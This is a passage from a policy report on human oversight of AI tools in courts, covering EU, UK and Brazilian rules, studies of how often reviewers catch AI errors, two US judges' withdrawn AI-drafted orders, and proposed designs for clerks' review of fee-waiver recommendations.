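The Act also makes automation easier. Organisations may take most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about them and let that person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses specially protected data, such as information about health. In fee waiver applications, a record of disability payments may reveal a health condition, so a court could find that the lighter rules cover a simple application based on wages but not one that includes such a record.

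Under the UK regulator's established guidance on AI, reviewers must do more than routinely apply a recommendation. They should weigh it, consider all the available data and any additional factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The regulator has been revising its guidance to match the Act, so a court should check which version is final.

Under both the EU and UK tests, signing off on a decision without real review will often not count as meaningful human involvement. The legal consequences differ more. In the EU, the court needs an exception before it can automate the decision. In the UK, it can usually automate the decision if it has safeguards in place, so the later right to human intervention matters more. That right offers little protection if the second reviewer has the same three minutes and the same information on screen as the first.

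### What low-risk uses still owe

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so a court that uses Tool A under the filter exemption must look for its duties in court rules, data-protection law and voluntary frameworks.

Brazil adjusts supervision to a tool's risk, level of automation and impact. One founding principle of its rules calls for human participation at every stage of development and implementation, except for auxiliary tools that increase efficiency, automate accessory tasks or support decisions. This exception, which read alone might even cover Tool B, does not exempt auxiliary tools from supervision, because a later article requires court systems to include human supervision and let the competent judge modify any AI output.

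Brazilian courts have other duties whatever the risk class. They must register a low-risk tool, with its purpose and a description of its objectives, before putting it into service. Electronic case systems must list the AI models and versions they use. A court must report any adverse event, including incidents that disrupt the service, to the national AI committee within 72 hours of identifying it. If Tool A sent a week's defences to the wrong queue, the court would have to report it even though sorting is a low-risk purpose.

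The Council on Criminal Justice calls its basic safeguards Level 1 requirements and recommends them for every AI system. For Tool A, a court would need to:

- present each label as a recommendation and show the information behind it;
- record each correction with a reason;
- train staff in the tool's limits, its known failures and automation bias before they use it;
- tell the public in plain language what the tool does, what it costs and who is accountable;
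- publish how often staff override it, and why;
- collect only the data the tool needs;
- run a pilot, then monitor errors, including differences between groups.

Recording the reason for each correction is probably the most tedious item, but the time it takes is reasonable even for software that only labels documents. Suppose Tool A handles 100,000 filings a year and staff relabel 3% of them. At 30 seconds for each reason, the court would spend 25 hours a year and have a list of 3,000 mistakes showing which labels cause trouble. A short menu of reasons would take even less time.

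The Council on Criminal Justice recommends some protections only for substantial-risk systems. They are procedures that let people challenge AI-influenced decisions, learn how AI affected their case and present new information, and protection for staff who report problems. For Tool A, a court should consider offering at least a way to challenge decisions, because a litigant whose defence is lost in the wrong queue needs a quick way to report the error.

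A person does not need to examine every output of a low-risk tool. If the court reviews only some of Tool A's labels, the seven conditions apply to those reviews and to the clerk who responds to a complaint. The court can set the number of reviews in proportion to the risk, but a review is still useless if the reviewer lacks the documents or the power to correct the label.

### Whether judges should be the overseers

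Judges seem well suited to the role that Article 26 describes. They have legal authority, practice in weighing evidence and protection from managers who want a particular result, and they must take responsibility for the decision anyway.

In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines what happens if courts rely on these qualities and make the judges who use a tool responsible for overseeing it under the AI Act. After considering judges' professional duties, skills, motivations and biases, Banks concludes that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too big a task for judges alone and proposes a different way to involve them. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It notes that judges may lack full control over the systems and calls for dedicated oversight bodies.

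The invented figures show one reason to agree. Suppose again that 120 of Tool B's 160 wrong refusals come from misread disability payments, and that five judges share the reviews equally. Each would see about 67 recommended refusals a month, two of them with this error. A careful judge might correct both and never realise that the tool had a systematic fault. Someone who saw all five queues would have ten examples a month. That person could also ask the vendor for a correction or suspend the tool, which an individual judge usually cannot do.

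Judicial training doesn't remove every bias. Judges can still show selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches what they already believe. Even without outside pressure, a judge who suspects that certain applicants exaggerate their poverty may question a recommendation to approve an application but accept a recommendation to refuse one.

The strongest argument for keeping judges in charge is their independence. An oversight body run by a justice ministry could tell courts which recommendations to trust, or ask why one judge overrides the tool more often than the others. Even a body inside the judiciary could undermine their independence if it published figures for individual judges. A separate body might also make judges less careful, since each could assume the other was checking. And it would cost money that a small court may not have.

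These objections mostly concern what the body does. It could test the tool, look for patterns across cases and decide whether to suspend the tool, while judges kept control of every individual decision and had seats on the body. The EDPS describes a related proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers can also be biased or mistaken. It recommends rotating overseers, involving several people in oversight decisions and letting those affected challenge the arrangements in court.

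This division of work is even more important for small decisions, because the reviewer is often a clerk without a judge's security of tenure. The clerk's manager may control their workload, targets and promotion. A clerk who notices that Tool B keeps misreading disability payments should be able to report it to someone outside their line of management. Several small courts could share a team to receive these reports, which would also see enough cases to recognise the pattern.

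## How well people catch AI errors

A reviewer with the right documents, enough time and the authority to disagree may still miss a wrong recommendation. A court needs to know the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. Most research on courts instead measures related outcomes, such as whether decisions improved once judges had a tool.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

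In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments require human oversight without checking whether people can provide it. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk tools in US criminal justice and child protection. They range from the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions to a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions made with facial recognition. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. When they mentioned research on how people use algorithms, they usually did so to warn that people rely too much on algorithms.

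Green concludes from that research that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. As a result, requiring human oversight can make a faulty tool look acceptable and leave a junior official to take the blame for its mistakes. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that a tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. The public would then have to review and approve that justification.

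"Reliably" is a demanding standard. If a clerk catches half of Tool B's 160 wrong refusals, the review is unreliable but still gets 80 people a year the waiver they qualify for. The review does harm if the court assumes the clerk catches all 160 and stops looking for the other 80. Green uses "human oversight" only for the judgement a person makes when an algorithm produces a particular output, so his criticism doesn't extend to testing, auditing or suspending a tool.

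### Judges and officials with risk scores

Much of the research concerns scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined Virginia, where judges receive such scores when sentencing people for felonies. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations linked to them. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

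Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges had aims that the algorithm was not designed to serve. For example, a judge may see a defendant's youth as a reason for leniency, while a prediction tool counts it as a sign of risk. A judge who departs from the score has therefore not necessarily caught an error, so a court's count of overrides does not measure how many errors its reviewers caught.

Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls the first field experiment of its kind. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the judge at a first hearing saw a risk score and a recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge decided whether to release the arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better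 decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations did not make the bail decisions more accurate and that the score on its own did worse than the judge.

That result may not hold for a court where every file comes with a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations built on the Dane County data to show that the measured effect can depend on how researchers assign the scored cases to judges. A judge who sees a score only occasionally still has to decide other cases without one, and may rely on the scores less.

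In experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2022, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias and selective adherence in public officials. People followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person it concerned. Civil servants did not show this pattern in a later experiment, run soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to police childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers' behaviour depends partly on recent news, and the results of a single test of a court's staff could soon be out of date.

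### Reviewers who work with language models

The experiment most relevant to small court decisions tested AI help with default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. In California, a company that has bought old consumer debts can get one only if its file meets roughly a dozen requirements. Court staff have a few minutes to check each file, and the files average about 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that uses a language model to check seven requirements. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each and links its explanation to passages in the file.

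The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. A randomly chosen group had the assistant, and the others worked alone. The researchers compared 217 reviews from each group with answers that three annotators had settled by majority vote. Students with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate, a gain of 4.9 percentage points, and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

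Accuracy counts both defects caught and valid files left alone. The figures for defects alone are less impressive:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without the assistant | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 35 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 75% | 67% |
| Request matches the original claim | 19 | 58% | 95% |
| Balance of the debt | 17 | 82% | 76% |
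| Record of who has owned the debt | 9 | 56% | 56% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Total | 105 | 77% | 83% |

The published rates imply that students working alone missed 24 defects and students with the assistant missed 18. The whole improvement came from one requirement, that the request match the original claim. Across the other requirements, the group with the assistant caught one defect fewer. Most of the gain in accuracy came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid files. That helps creditors with good claims, but a court that buys such a tool to protect debtors should look at missed defects separately from wrongly rejected files.

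Worledge and colleagues also compared students who had the assistant with the assistant working alone. The students were equally accurate on two of the seven requirements, one or two percentage points more accurate on four, and three points less accurate on one. The researchers take this as a sign that people and the tool make different errors and can correct each other. That may be right, but the differences are small, and the study does not report how many of the assistant's wrong recommendations the students corrected, which is the catch rate that matters for Tool B.

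AI tools that direct readers to the original document may work better than tools that replace it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints, AI highlighting within the complaints, or no help. Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries made no measurable difference. Students who read a highlighted complaint can still see the whole text and notice what the software missed.

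*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with real judges. The experiment randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups to test JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches a collection of Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. The first group, of 1,197 judges, got the chatbot and training in how to use it, including how to check its answers against legal sources. The second, of 180, got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The third, of 182, got only the general course.

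Court records exist only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts that had more trained judges with districts that had fewer. In a district where about 20% of judges had the chatbot and the training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year. This effect is surprisingly large, because if other judges' output stayed the same, each trained judge would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases.

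The study provides little evidence about missed errors. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, but people appeal only if they notice a problem and can afford to act on it. Data on how many judgments higher courts overturned will take years to arrive. The study also used a language model to compare judgments written before and after the rollout. The model rated the later ones better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about 71% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other. Better writing is a benefit, but a well-written judgment can still be based on a factual error.

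### Automation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation, for example by refusing a waiver because Tool B counted a disability payment as income. Or the reviewer may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, such as a missing page that nobody looks for once the screen shows "complete". Earlier research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on software, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces the bias. This makes the bias a greater risk in small decisions, where clerks often work quickly and few people outside the case look at the result.

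Telling staff to be more sceptical is not a complete answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. A sceptical reviewer would therefore catch more errors but also waste time on correct answers or change them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* calls the opposite of automation bias "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgement even when evidence shows the software is more accurate.

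Language models' mistakes are harder to catch because they come in fluent text. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and experienced examiners found basic errors of legal logic and procedure in the written judgments. One comment was that such a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The paper tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well make fewer of these errors, but better prose would not make the remaining errors easier to see.

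Reviewers can miss some errors even when they check the sources. US public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries and misread cases were harder to detect than invented citations. One described asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The tool might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that does not support it. A clerk who confirms only that the case exists would miss this error. To catch it, the clerk has to read the relevant part of the case, which takes much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

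### Anchoring on a first draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges by Cornell and Vanderbilt researchers. In the study, anchoring, framing and other biases influenced the judges' decisions in ways that could produce errors, so experience on the bench evidently did not remove the effect.

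A draft can anchor a reader in more ways than a number can. If Tool B produces a page of reasons for refusing a waiver, that page already includes some facts and rules and leaves out others. A clerk editing it will correct a wrong date or an awkward sentence, but is less likely to ask why it omits the applicant's medical bills, because nothing in the text prompts the question. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an especially seductive anchor because it looks like a lawyer's work. The piece is a commentary, not an experiment, and its publisher sells legal AI. It is reasonable to infer that AI drafts also anchor judges, but the study of magistrate judges predates language models, so this still needs a direct test.

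Deciding a case before reading the AI's draft should help. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who has AI prepare timelines of his cases, sometimes has it draft rulings in fields he knows well, but only after he has reached his decision, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). This protects the outcome better than the reasoning. A judge who has already decided may accept a weak argument in the draft because it supports that decision, and the losing party then gets an explanation that was not really the judge's own.

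### Rare errors and more accurate tools

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. A clerk who checks 25 of Tool B's recommended refusals a day will see about one wrong refusal daily. If a new version is wrong in 1% of its refusals instead of 4%, the clerk will see about one every four days. After several weeks of mostly correct recommendations, a quick look may feel sufficient, and it will seem to be working because missed errors rarely come back to the clerk.

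The evidence that lawyers check AI output more carefully after being misled by an error is indirect. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how carefully they check AI output. Students who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who had never come across one. This fits the idea that experience of errors leads people to check, but careful students may simply find more false citations, and people tend to overstate how much they check. If the idea is right, staff who start with a very accurate tool may never develop the habit of checking.

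The errors that are easiest to catch are also the first to disappear as tools improve. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites tests in which general-purpose language models answered 58% to 82% of case-law questions incorrectly, while commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests predate current models. Users who got wrong answers that often learned quickly to check. With better models, invented cases become less common, and the remaining errors are more often misread exceptions or omitted facts.

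Accuracy has another, less obvious effect on reviewers. Suppose a clerk catches 75% of Tool B's wrong refusals but also overturns 5% of the correct ones by mistake. The table compares the current tool with a version that makes a quarter as many errors:

| | Current Tool B | More accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals a year | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong refusals the clerk corrects | 120 | 30 |
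| Correct refusals the clerk overturns | 192 | 198 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 38% | 13% |

The clerk is equally skilled in both columns, but with the better tool, seven out of eight overrides are mistakes. A manager who checks the overrides will tell the clerk to trust the tool more, and the clerk will then miss more of the 40 people who should have had a waiver. That advice would often be wrong for fee waivers, because a mistaken override usually costs the court one fee, while an applicant may lose their claim if the clerk misses an error.

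This is not a reason for a court to prefer a worse tool. If clerks caught 75% of errors with either version, the new one would leave 10 wrong refusals a year instead of 40. But if they caught 90% of the old tool's errors and only 50% of the new one's, the new tool would leave 20 and the old one 16. A court that upgrades its software therefore has to measure its reviewers' catch rate again, as well as the tool's error rate.

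### Two orders that US federal judges withdrew

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious mistakes. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges about AI, and in their replies they explained in unusual detail what went wrong.

Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. According to Grassley (2025), defence lawyers told the court on 22 July that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted passages that do not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated how some of those cases ended. Neals (2025) explains that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers banned this, but staff and interns had been told of the rule only by word of mouth.

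Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a case brought by a teachers' federation against state officials. In a letter questioning him, Grassley (2025) wrote that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the statute and referred to declarations by four people who do not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) says that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information on the court's docket. He replaced the order on 23 July.

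The judges in these cases say nobody reviewed the texts, so the cases do not prove that judges miss AI errors. Both chambers normally put a draft through several levels of review, including tools that check citations, but both judges say staff posted an early draft that had skipped this process. The cases show that a careful review procedure can fail if a text can reach the docket without going through it. Neither judge explains how an unfinished draft was issued as the court's decision.

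Their changes address only part of this. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the chambers' review policy. A written rule is clearer, but the intern had also broken a strict policy at the law school, so another prohibition may not stop someone determined to save time. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft. The printed cases should expose an invented or misquoted precedent, but finding the four people who had nothing to do with the case would have required comparing the draft with the court file. Neither letter describes a control that would physically prevent staff from posting an unreviewed draft.

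In New Jersey, the lawyers took three weeks to raise the errors. In Mississippi, the court replaced the order after three days. The lawyers in both cases had a reason to read every line, but a debtor who receives a wrong payment order or an applicant who is wrongly refused a waiver will rarely have a lawyer.

### Evidence in favour of reviewers

People can catch wrong outputs when they have information the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and use a risk score to help decide which to investigate. For some calls, the system displayed a wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the call as well as the score, so they could notice when the two did not match. The Dane County result is consistent with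 this, since the judge did better than the score alone.

This supports giving Tool B's reviewers the applicant's letter as well as the figures the tool used. The tool's accuracy also matters. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate, and says that how best to combine people and AI remains an important question.

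Training seems to change how people use a tool, but there is less evidence that it helps them catch errors. In Pakistan, judges with specific training sent JudgeGPT about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for judges who had only the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. Mehmood and colleagues think this shift helps explain the results. The shift would reduce the number of errors judges have to catch, which may be easier than teaching them to catch errors better.

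A fair assessment also has to count the errors people make without AI. Before testing their assistant, Worledge and colleagues audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had given default judgment. They found 37 with errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment, four where the court should have awarded less, and four that should not have led to a default judgment at all. In a separate sample of 100 requests, six had major defects of this kind, and the court had rejected none for failing the requirements in the audit.

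The law students did much better. Without AI, they rejected 79% of the cases with major defects, and with the assistant, 86%. The comparison with the court is rough, because the students' files came from both of these samples and the students also rejected many valid cases. But the gap between the court and the unassisted students is far larger than the gap between students with and without AI. The students had an explicit checklist and up to 10 minutes per case, while court staff may have as little as four. A court with a similar problem should measure how much it could gain from a checklist and six more minutes per case before it attributes the whole improvement to the software.

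Irrelevant details can influence human judges as well. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes an experiment by Posner and Saran in which GPT-4o, an older language model, applied precedent correctly and was less affected than real judges by sympathy for the defendant. That is an advantage if the law makes sympathy irrelevant, but a weakness if the rules require an assessment of hardship, as they often do for people who cannot pay a court fee.

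### What carries over to small decisions

In the bail and sentencing studies, people had to judge predictions. When a judge in Dane County disagreed with a risk score, nobody could yet say who was right. Most errors in fee waivers and payment orders concern facts already on file, such as whether a payslip shows €900 or €1,900, and a clerk can check these by opening the document. Clerks could therefore catch a larger share of errors in small decisions than the research on risk scores suggests, if they have the document and time to read it.

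Clerks' working conditions, however, may make them more likely than bail judges to miss AI errors. Bail judges decide in public, in front of lawyers, with someone's liberty at stake. A clerk may process dozens of similar applications alone and learn that a refusal was wrong only if the applicant complains. Time pressure, little accountability and repetition all encourage automation bias and reduce vigilance.

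The general findings from bail and sentencing probably carry over: a recommendation changes people's decisions without necessarily improving them, and people may depart from it for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. The percentages do not carry over. The default-judgment experiment is a better guide for Tool B because the work in both consists of checking documents against fixed requirements under time pressure. However, its students were new to the task and worked for a single four-hour session, and Worledge and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on the tool too much or too little over weeks and months. They plan a year-long study in the court itself.

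Until such results exist, a court planning to use Tool B has no published catch rate it can safely use. Clerks would miss 32 wrong refusals a year if they caught 80% of them, and 112 if they caught 30%. The court's files would look the same in both cases, because a clerk would have examined and signed every refusal.

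## Setting up the review step

A court has to tell its clerks how to review AI output even if it has no reliable estimate of how often they catch errors. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft from the UK's data-protection regulator, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A court setting up a review step has to make six choices, and it can detect the usual failures from data that is easy to collect.

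| Choice | Common failure | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases a person sees | Staff look only where the tool points | Nobody has opened a recommended grant for months |
| Before or after the output | The clerk starts from the tool's answer | Clerks refuse far more often when they can see a recommendation to refuse |
| What the screen shows | The answer is easier to find than the evidence | Clerks decide without opening the payslips |
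| How long review takes | Staff work to a daily target | Clerks approve recommendations faster than anyone could read the file |
| What to record | Staff explain only their disagreements | The same sentence appears in files with different facts |
| Who takes doubtful cases | Nobody has time for them | Clerks refer no cases, or referred cases wait for weeks |

No single sign proves that staff are approving cases without checking them properly. Quick decisions may come from easy files, and a lack of referrals may mean that the rules are clear. If two signs appear in the same queue, somebody should re-read a batch of its files.

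Two data-protection authorities offer practical advice on most of these choices. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a consultation draft from March 2025. The Dutch government announced the finished guidelines that July, in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), so a court should use the finished guidelines instead of the draft.

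### Which cases a person sees

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, already uses a version of automatic grants. When people apply for a visitor record, a tool approves eligibility in the most routine files and sends the rest to officers, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The tool never refuses anyone or recommends refusal. An officer does the security and criminal checks in every case and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a similar tool for visitor visas.

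Canadian officers approve most of the files the tool sends them, so a file's presence in their queue tells them little about the right answer. If a queue held only Tool B's recommended refusals, clerks would know the recommendation before they opened a file. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests adding random cases that the algorithm did not select. Adding 5% of Tool B's recommended grants would put 800 grants among 4,000 refusals, but a clerk who always guessed "refusal" would still match Tool B's recommendation five times out of six. An even mix would take 3,200 more grants and, at 10 minutes each, 533 more hours. The small sample is still useful because it reveals wrong grants, which nobody complains about.

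Automated triage can also shape outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, according to a study reported in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. IRCC says its officers control every final decision. Both can be true, because an officer may look harder for problems in a file the software did not clear.

The UK regulator found a related problem in recruitment. Employers said their hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates themselves, but ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates. The scores therefore determined which candidates got a person's attention. A court would repeat this mistake if its clerk reviewed waiver applications in order of their chance of success and ran out of time before the end of the list. Reviewing them in order of arrival avoids this.

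### A provisional view before the recommendation

A clerk can read the file and record "grant" or "refuse" before seeing Tool B's answer. The EDPS gives the example of AI-assisted radiology, where some workflows encourage clinicians to make an initial judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. The EDPS suggests this method for tasks that are not time-sensitive, which would include most fee waivers.

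If recording a provisional view takes one minute, 4,800 reviews a year will take 80 extra hours. A hurried clerk may also enter "refuse" every time and then follow the tool's answer. If this is happening, provisional views will differ from the tool's answers but final decisions almost never will. Conversely, a clerk who has committed to a view may defend it even when the tool's answer is right.

The court could also hide the recommendation and use Tool B only to sort applications. Showing the recommendation afterwards is worthwhile if the tool detects things that clerks miss, such as a second bank account. To find out whether it helps, someone can use the records to re-read the cases in which a clerk's view changed and count how many changes were improvements.

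### What appears on the screen

To limit anchoring, the screen should open with the applicant's documents, starting with any that the tool did not process. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that a red risk score can suggest guilt where there is none. For Tool B, "income €40 above the limit" with a link to the payslip is better than "refuse" in red. The buttons for granting and refusing should be the same size and take the same number of clicks, and neither should be preselected.

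The two authorities differ on showing scores. The EDPS checklist includes showing a confidence score, a number for how certain the system is, with each output. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says that a bare figure such as 0.5 means little without context, and cites research in which people were more likely to see a risk when the result included a risk score. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, from the lawyer's blog Meurrens on Immigration, makes a similar point about visa officers in Canada, who might be swayed if they know which tier the software gave an application. That is a presumption rather than a finding, but hiding the tier has no downside. A court can use confidence scores to decide which cases need more attention, while keeping the scores off the clerk's screen until the clerk has recorded a view.

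The checklist also calls for masking sensitive data that the reviewer does not need. Masking takes some care with Tool B, because if the screen hid that a payment was for a disability, the clerk could not notice that the tool had wrongly counted it as income.

### How long a review takes

The EDPS checklist includes limiting the workload for each shift and assigning no other duties during oversight work. A maximum protects the time reviewers have to read, while the daily minimum that many offices set reduces it. The court can work out the right maximum by timing experienced clerks on a varied batch of old files during the pilot.

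The same exercise gives a minimum review time. If a typical waiver file has 12 pages and each page takes 20 seconds to read, nobody can read the file in less than four minutes. Court staff in California may have little more than four seconds a page for an average debt file. A quick refusal deserves more suspicion than a quick grant, because the evidence that would justify a waiver may be on the last page.

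### Two ways to staff Tool B

Suppose the court has about 1,000 hours a year for review. Clerks could check every decision briefly or only the refusals thoroughly. All the figures below, including the catch rates, are assumptions.

In Design 1, clerks review all 20,000 applications for 3 minutes each, which takes 1,000 hours. They catch half the errors, so 80 of the 160 wrong refusals and 320 of the 640 wrong grants remain.

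In Design 2, clerks review all 4,000 recommended refusals and a random 5% of the 16,000 recommended grants. At 10 minutes per case, this takes 800 hours. They catch 80% of the errors in the cases they review, which leaves 32 wrong refusals. The 800 sampled grants contain about 32 wrong ones and the clerks catch about 26, so about 614 wrong grants remain across all 16,000.

Design 2 therefore protects 48 more applicants a year but lets through about 294 more wrong grants. With an average fee of €100, those grants cost the court about €29,400. If an hour of staff time costs €40, the 200 hours saved are worth €8,000, and the net cost is about €450 for each extra applicant protected. That is poor value if wrongly refused applicants simply pay the €100, but it looks better if some give up their claims. If the average claim is worth €5,000, the applicants' losses match the net cost when about one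 in 14 gives up. The court should make this choice openly, since it is spending public money to spare a small number of people a serious loss.

Different catch rates change some of these conclusions:

| Catch rate in Design 1 / Design 2 | Wrong refusals left in Design 1 / Design 2 | Wrong grants left in Design 1 / Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 80% | 80 / 32 | 320 / 614 |
| 30% / 60% | 112 / 64 | 448 / 621 |
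| 50% / 50% | 80 / 80 | 320 / 624 |
| 70% / 60% | 48 / 64 | 192 / 621 |

Design 2 is better for applicants only if the longer review raises the catch rate. If the extra seven minutes make no difference, the court saves 200 hours and loses about €30,000 in fees without helping anyone who was wrongly refused. The loss of fees is more certain than the saving in hours, which disappears if a proper review takes more than 12.5 minutes. Even perfect reviewers would leave 608 wrong grants in Design 2, because they never see 95% of the grants.

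The table leaves out correct recommendations that clerks change by mistake. In Design 1, clerks review 15,360 correct recommendations to grant. If they wrongly refuse one in 200, they create 77 new wrong refusals while removing 80, so applicants as a group gain almost nothing from the review. In Design 2, the same error rate would create about four. Under either design, a clerk who wants to refuse an application that Tool B recommends granting should first ask a colleague to check it.

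Reviewing every application for 10 minutes would take 3,333 hours. Compared with Design 2, the court would spend more than five extra hours to find each additional wrong grant and recover a €100 fee.

Design 2 is the better starting point for fee waivers, provided the court tests whether its clerks catch more errors in 10 minutes than in three.

### What to record

For each Tool B decision, the file should record the clerk's provisional view, the recommendation and software version, the final decision with its main reason, and any referral to a colleague. The software can log times and opened documents without extra work for the clerk. The Council on Criminal Justice asks for detailed decision logs and audit trails for all use of a substantial-risk system, so logging only overrides would not be enough.

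A log of changes can backfire by discouraging staff from overriding an algorithm. Staff in Poland's employment offices rarely went against their profiling tool. The tool's handbook told them that the system recorded every change, according to research that the Dutch Data Protection Authority cites. A trainer also warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

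Recording agreement and disagreement in the same way removes only part of this pressure, because a log of every minute and click is also surveillance of the clerk. The court should tell staff what the log is for, report results for the team, and look at one person's record only when there is a specific reason. Identical reasons should also be interpreted with caution. "Income above the limit" will be correct in many files, so the warning sign is a standard reason that does not fit the evidence.

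### Who takes doubtful cases

Many doubts concern a missing fact that the applicant knows. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an address field left empty because the applicant's address is protected. The clerk should be able to phone or write to the applicant before deciding. Such requests can burden the applicant, so the clerk should ask only for information that could change the decision.

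Other doubts need a second opinion, which the EDPS says can be organised in two ways. In a sequential check, a second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, each person decides without knowing the other's answer, so neither influences the other. The EDPS checklist includes independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects. Read literally, this item would cover every refused waiver and add 667 hours to Design 2. If clerks instead refer the 10% of refusals they find hardest and a colleague spends 15 minutes on each, the review adds 100 hours. A second reviewer also helps less than if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, because both may misread the same disability payment.

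The checklist calls for a tie-breaker when reviewers disagree with each other or when a reviewer disagrees with a system's high-confidence output. A court should be wary of using one in the second case, because it makes disagreeing with Tool B harder than agreeing. It is better to refer a case when the clerk is unsure, whatever the tool recommended. If two reviewers still disagree about a waiver, the court can grant it where the law allows, since a mistaken waiver usually costs one fee.

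The person who settles doubtful cases should not be responsible for the court's income. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. For faults that affect many cases, the checklist includes giving staff the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

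### Planted test cases

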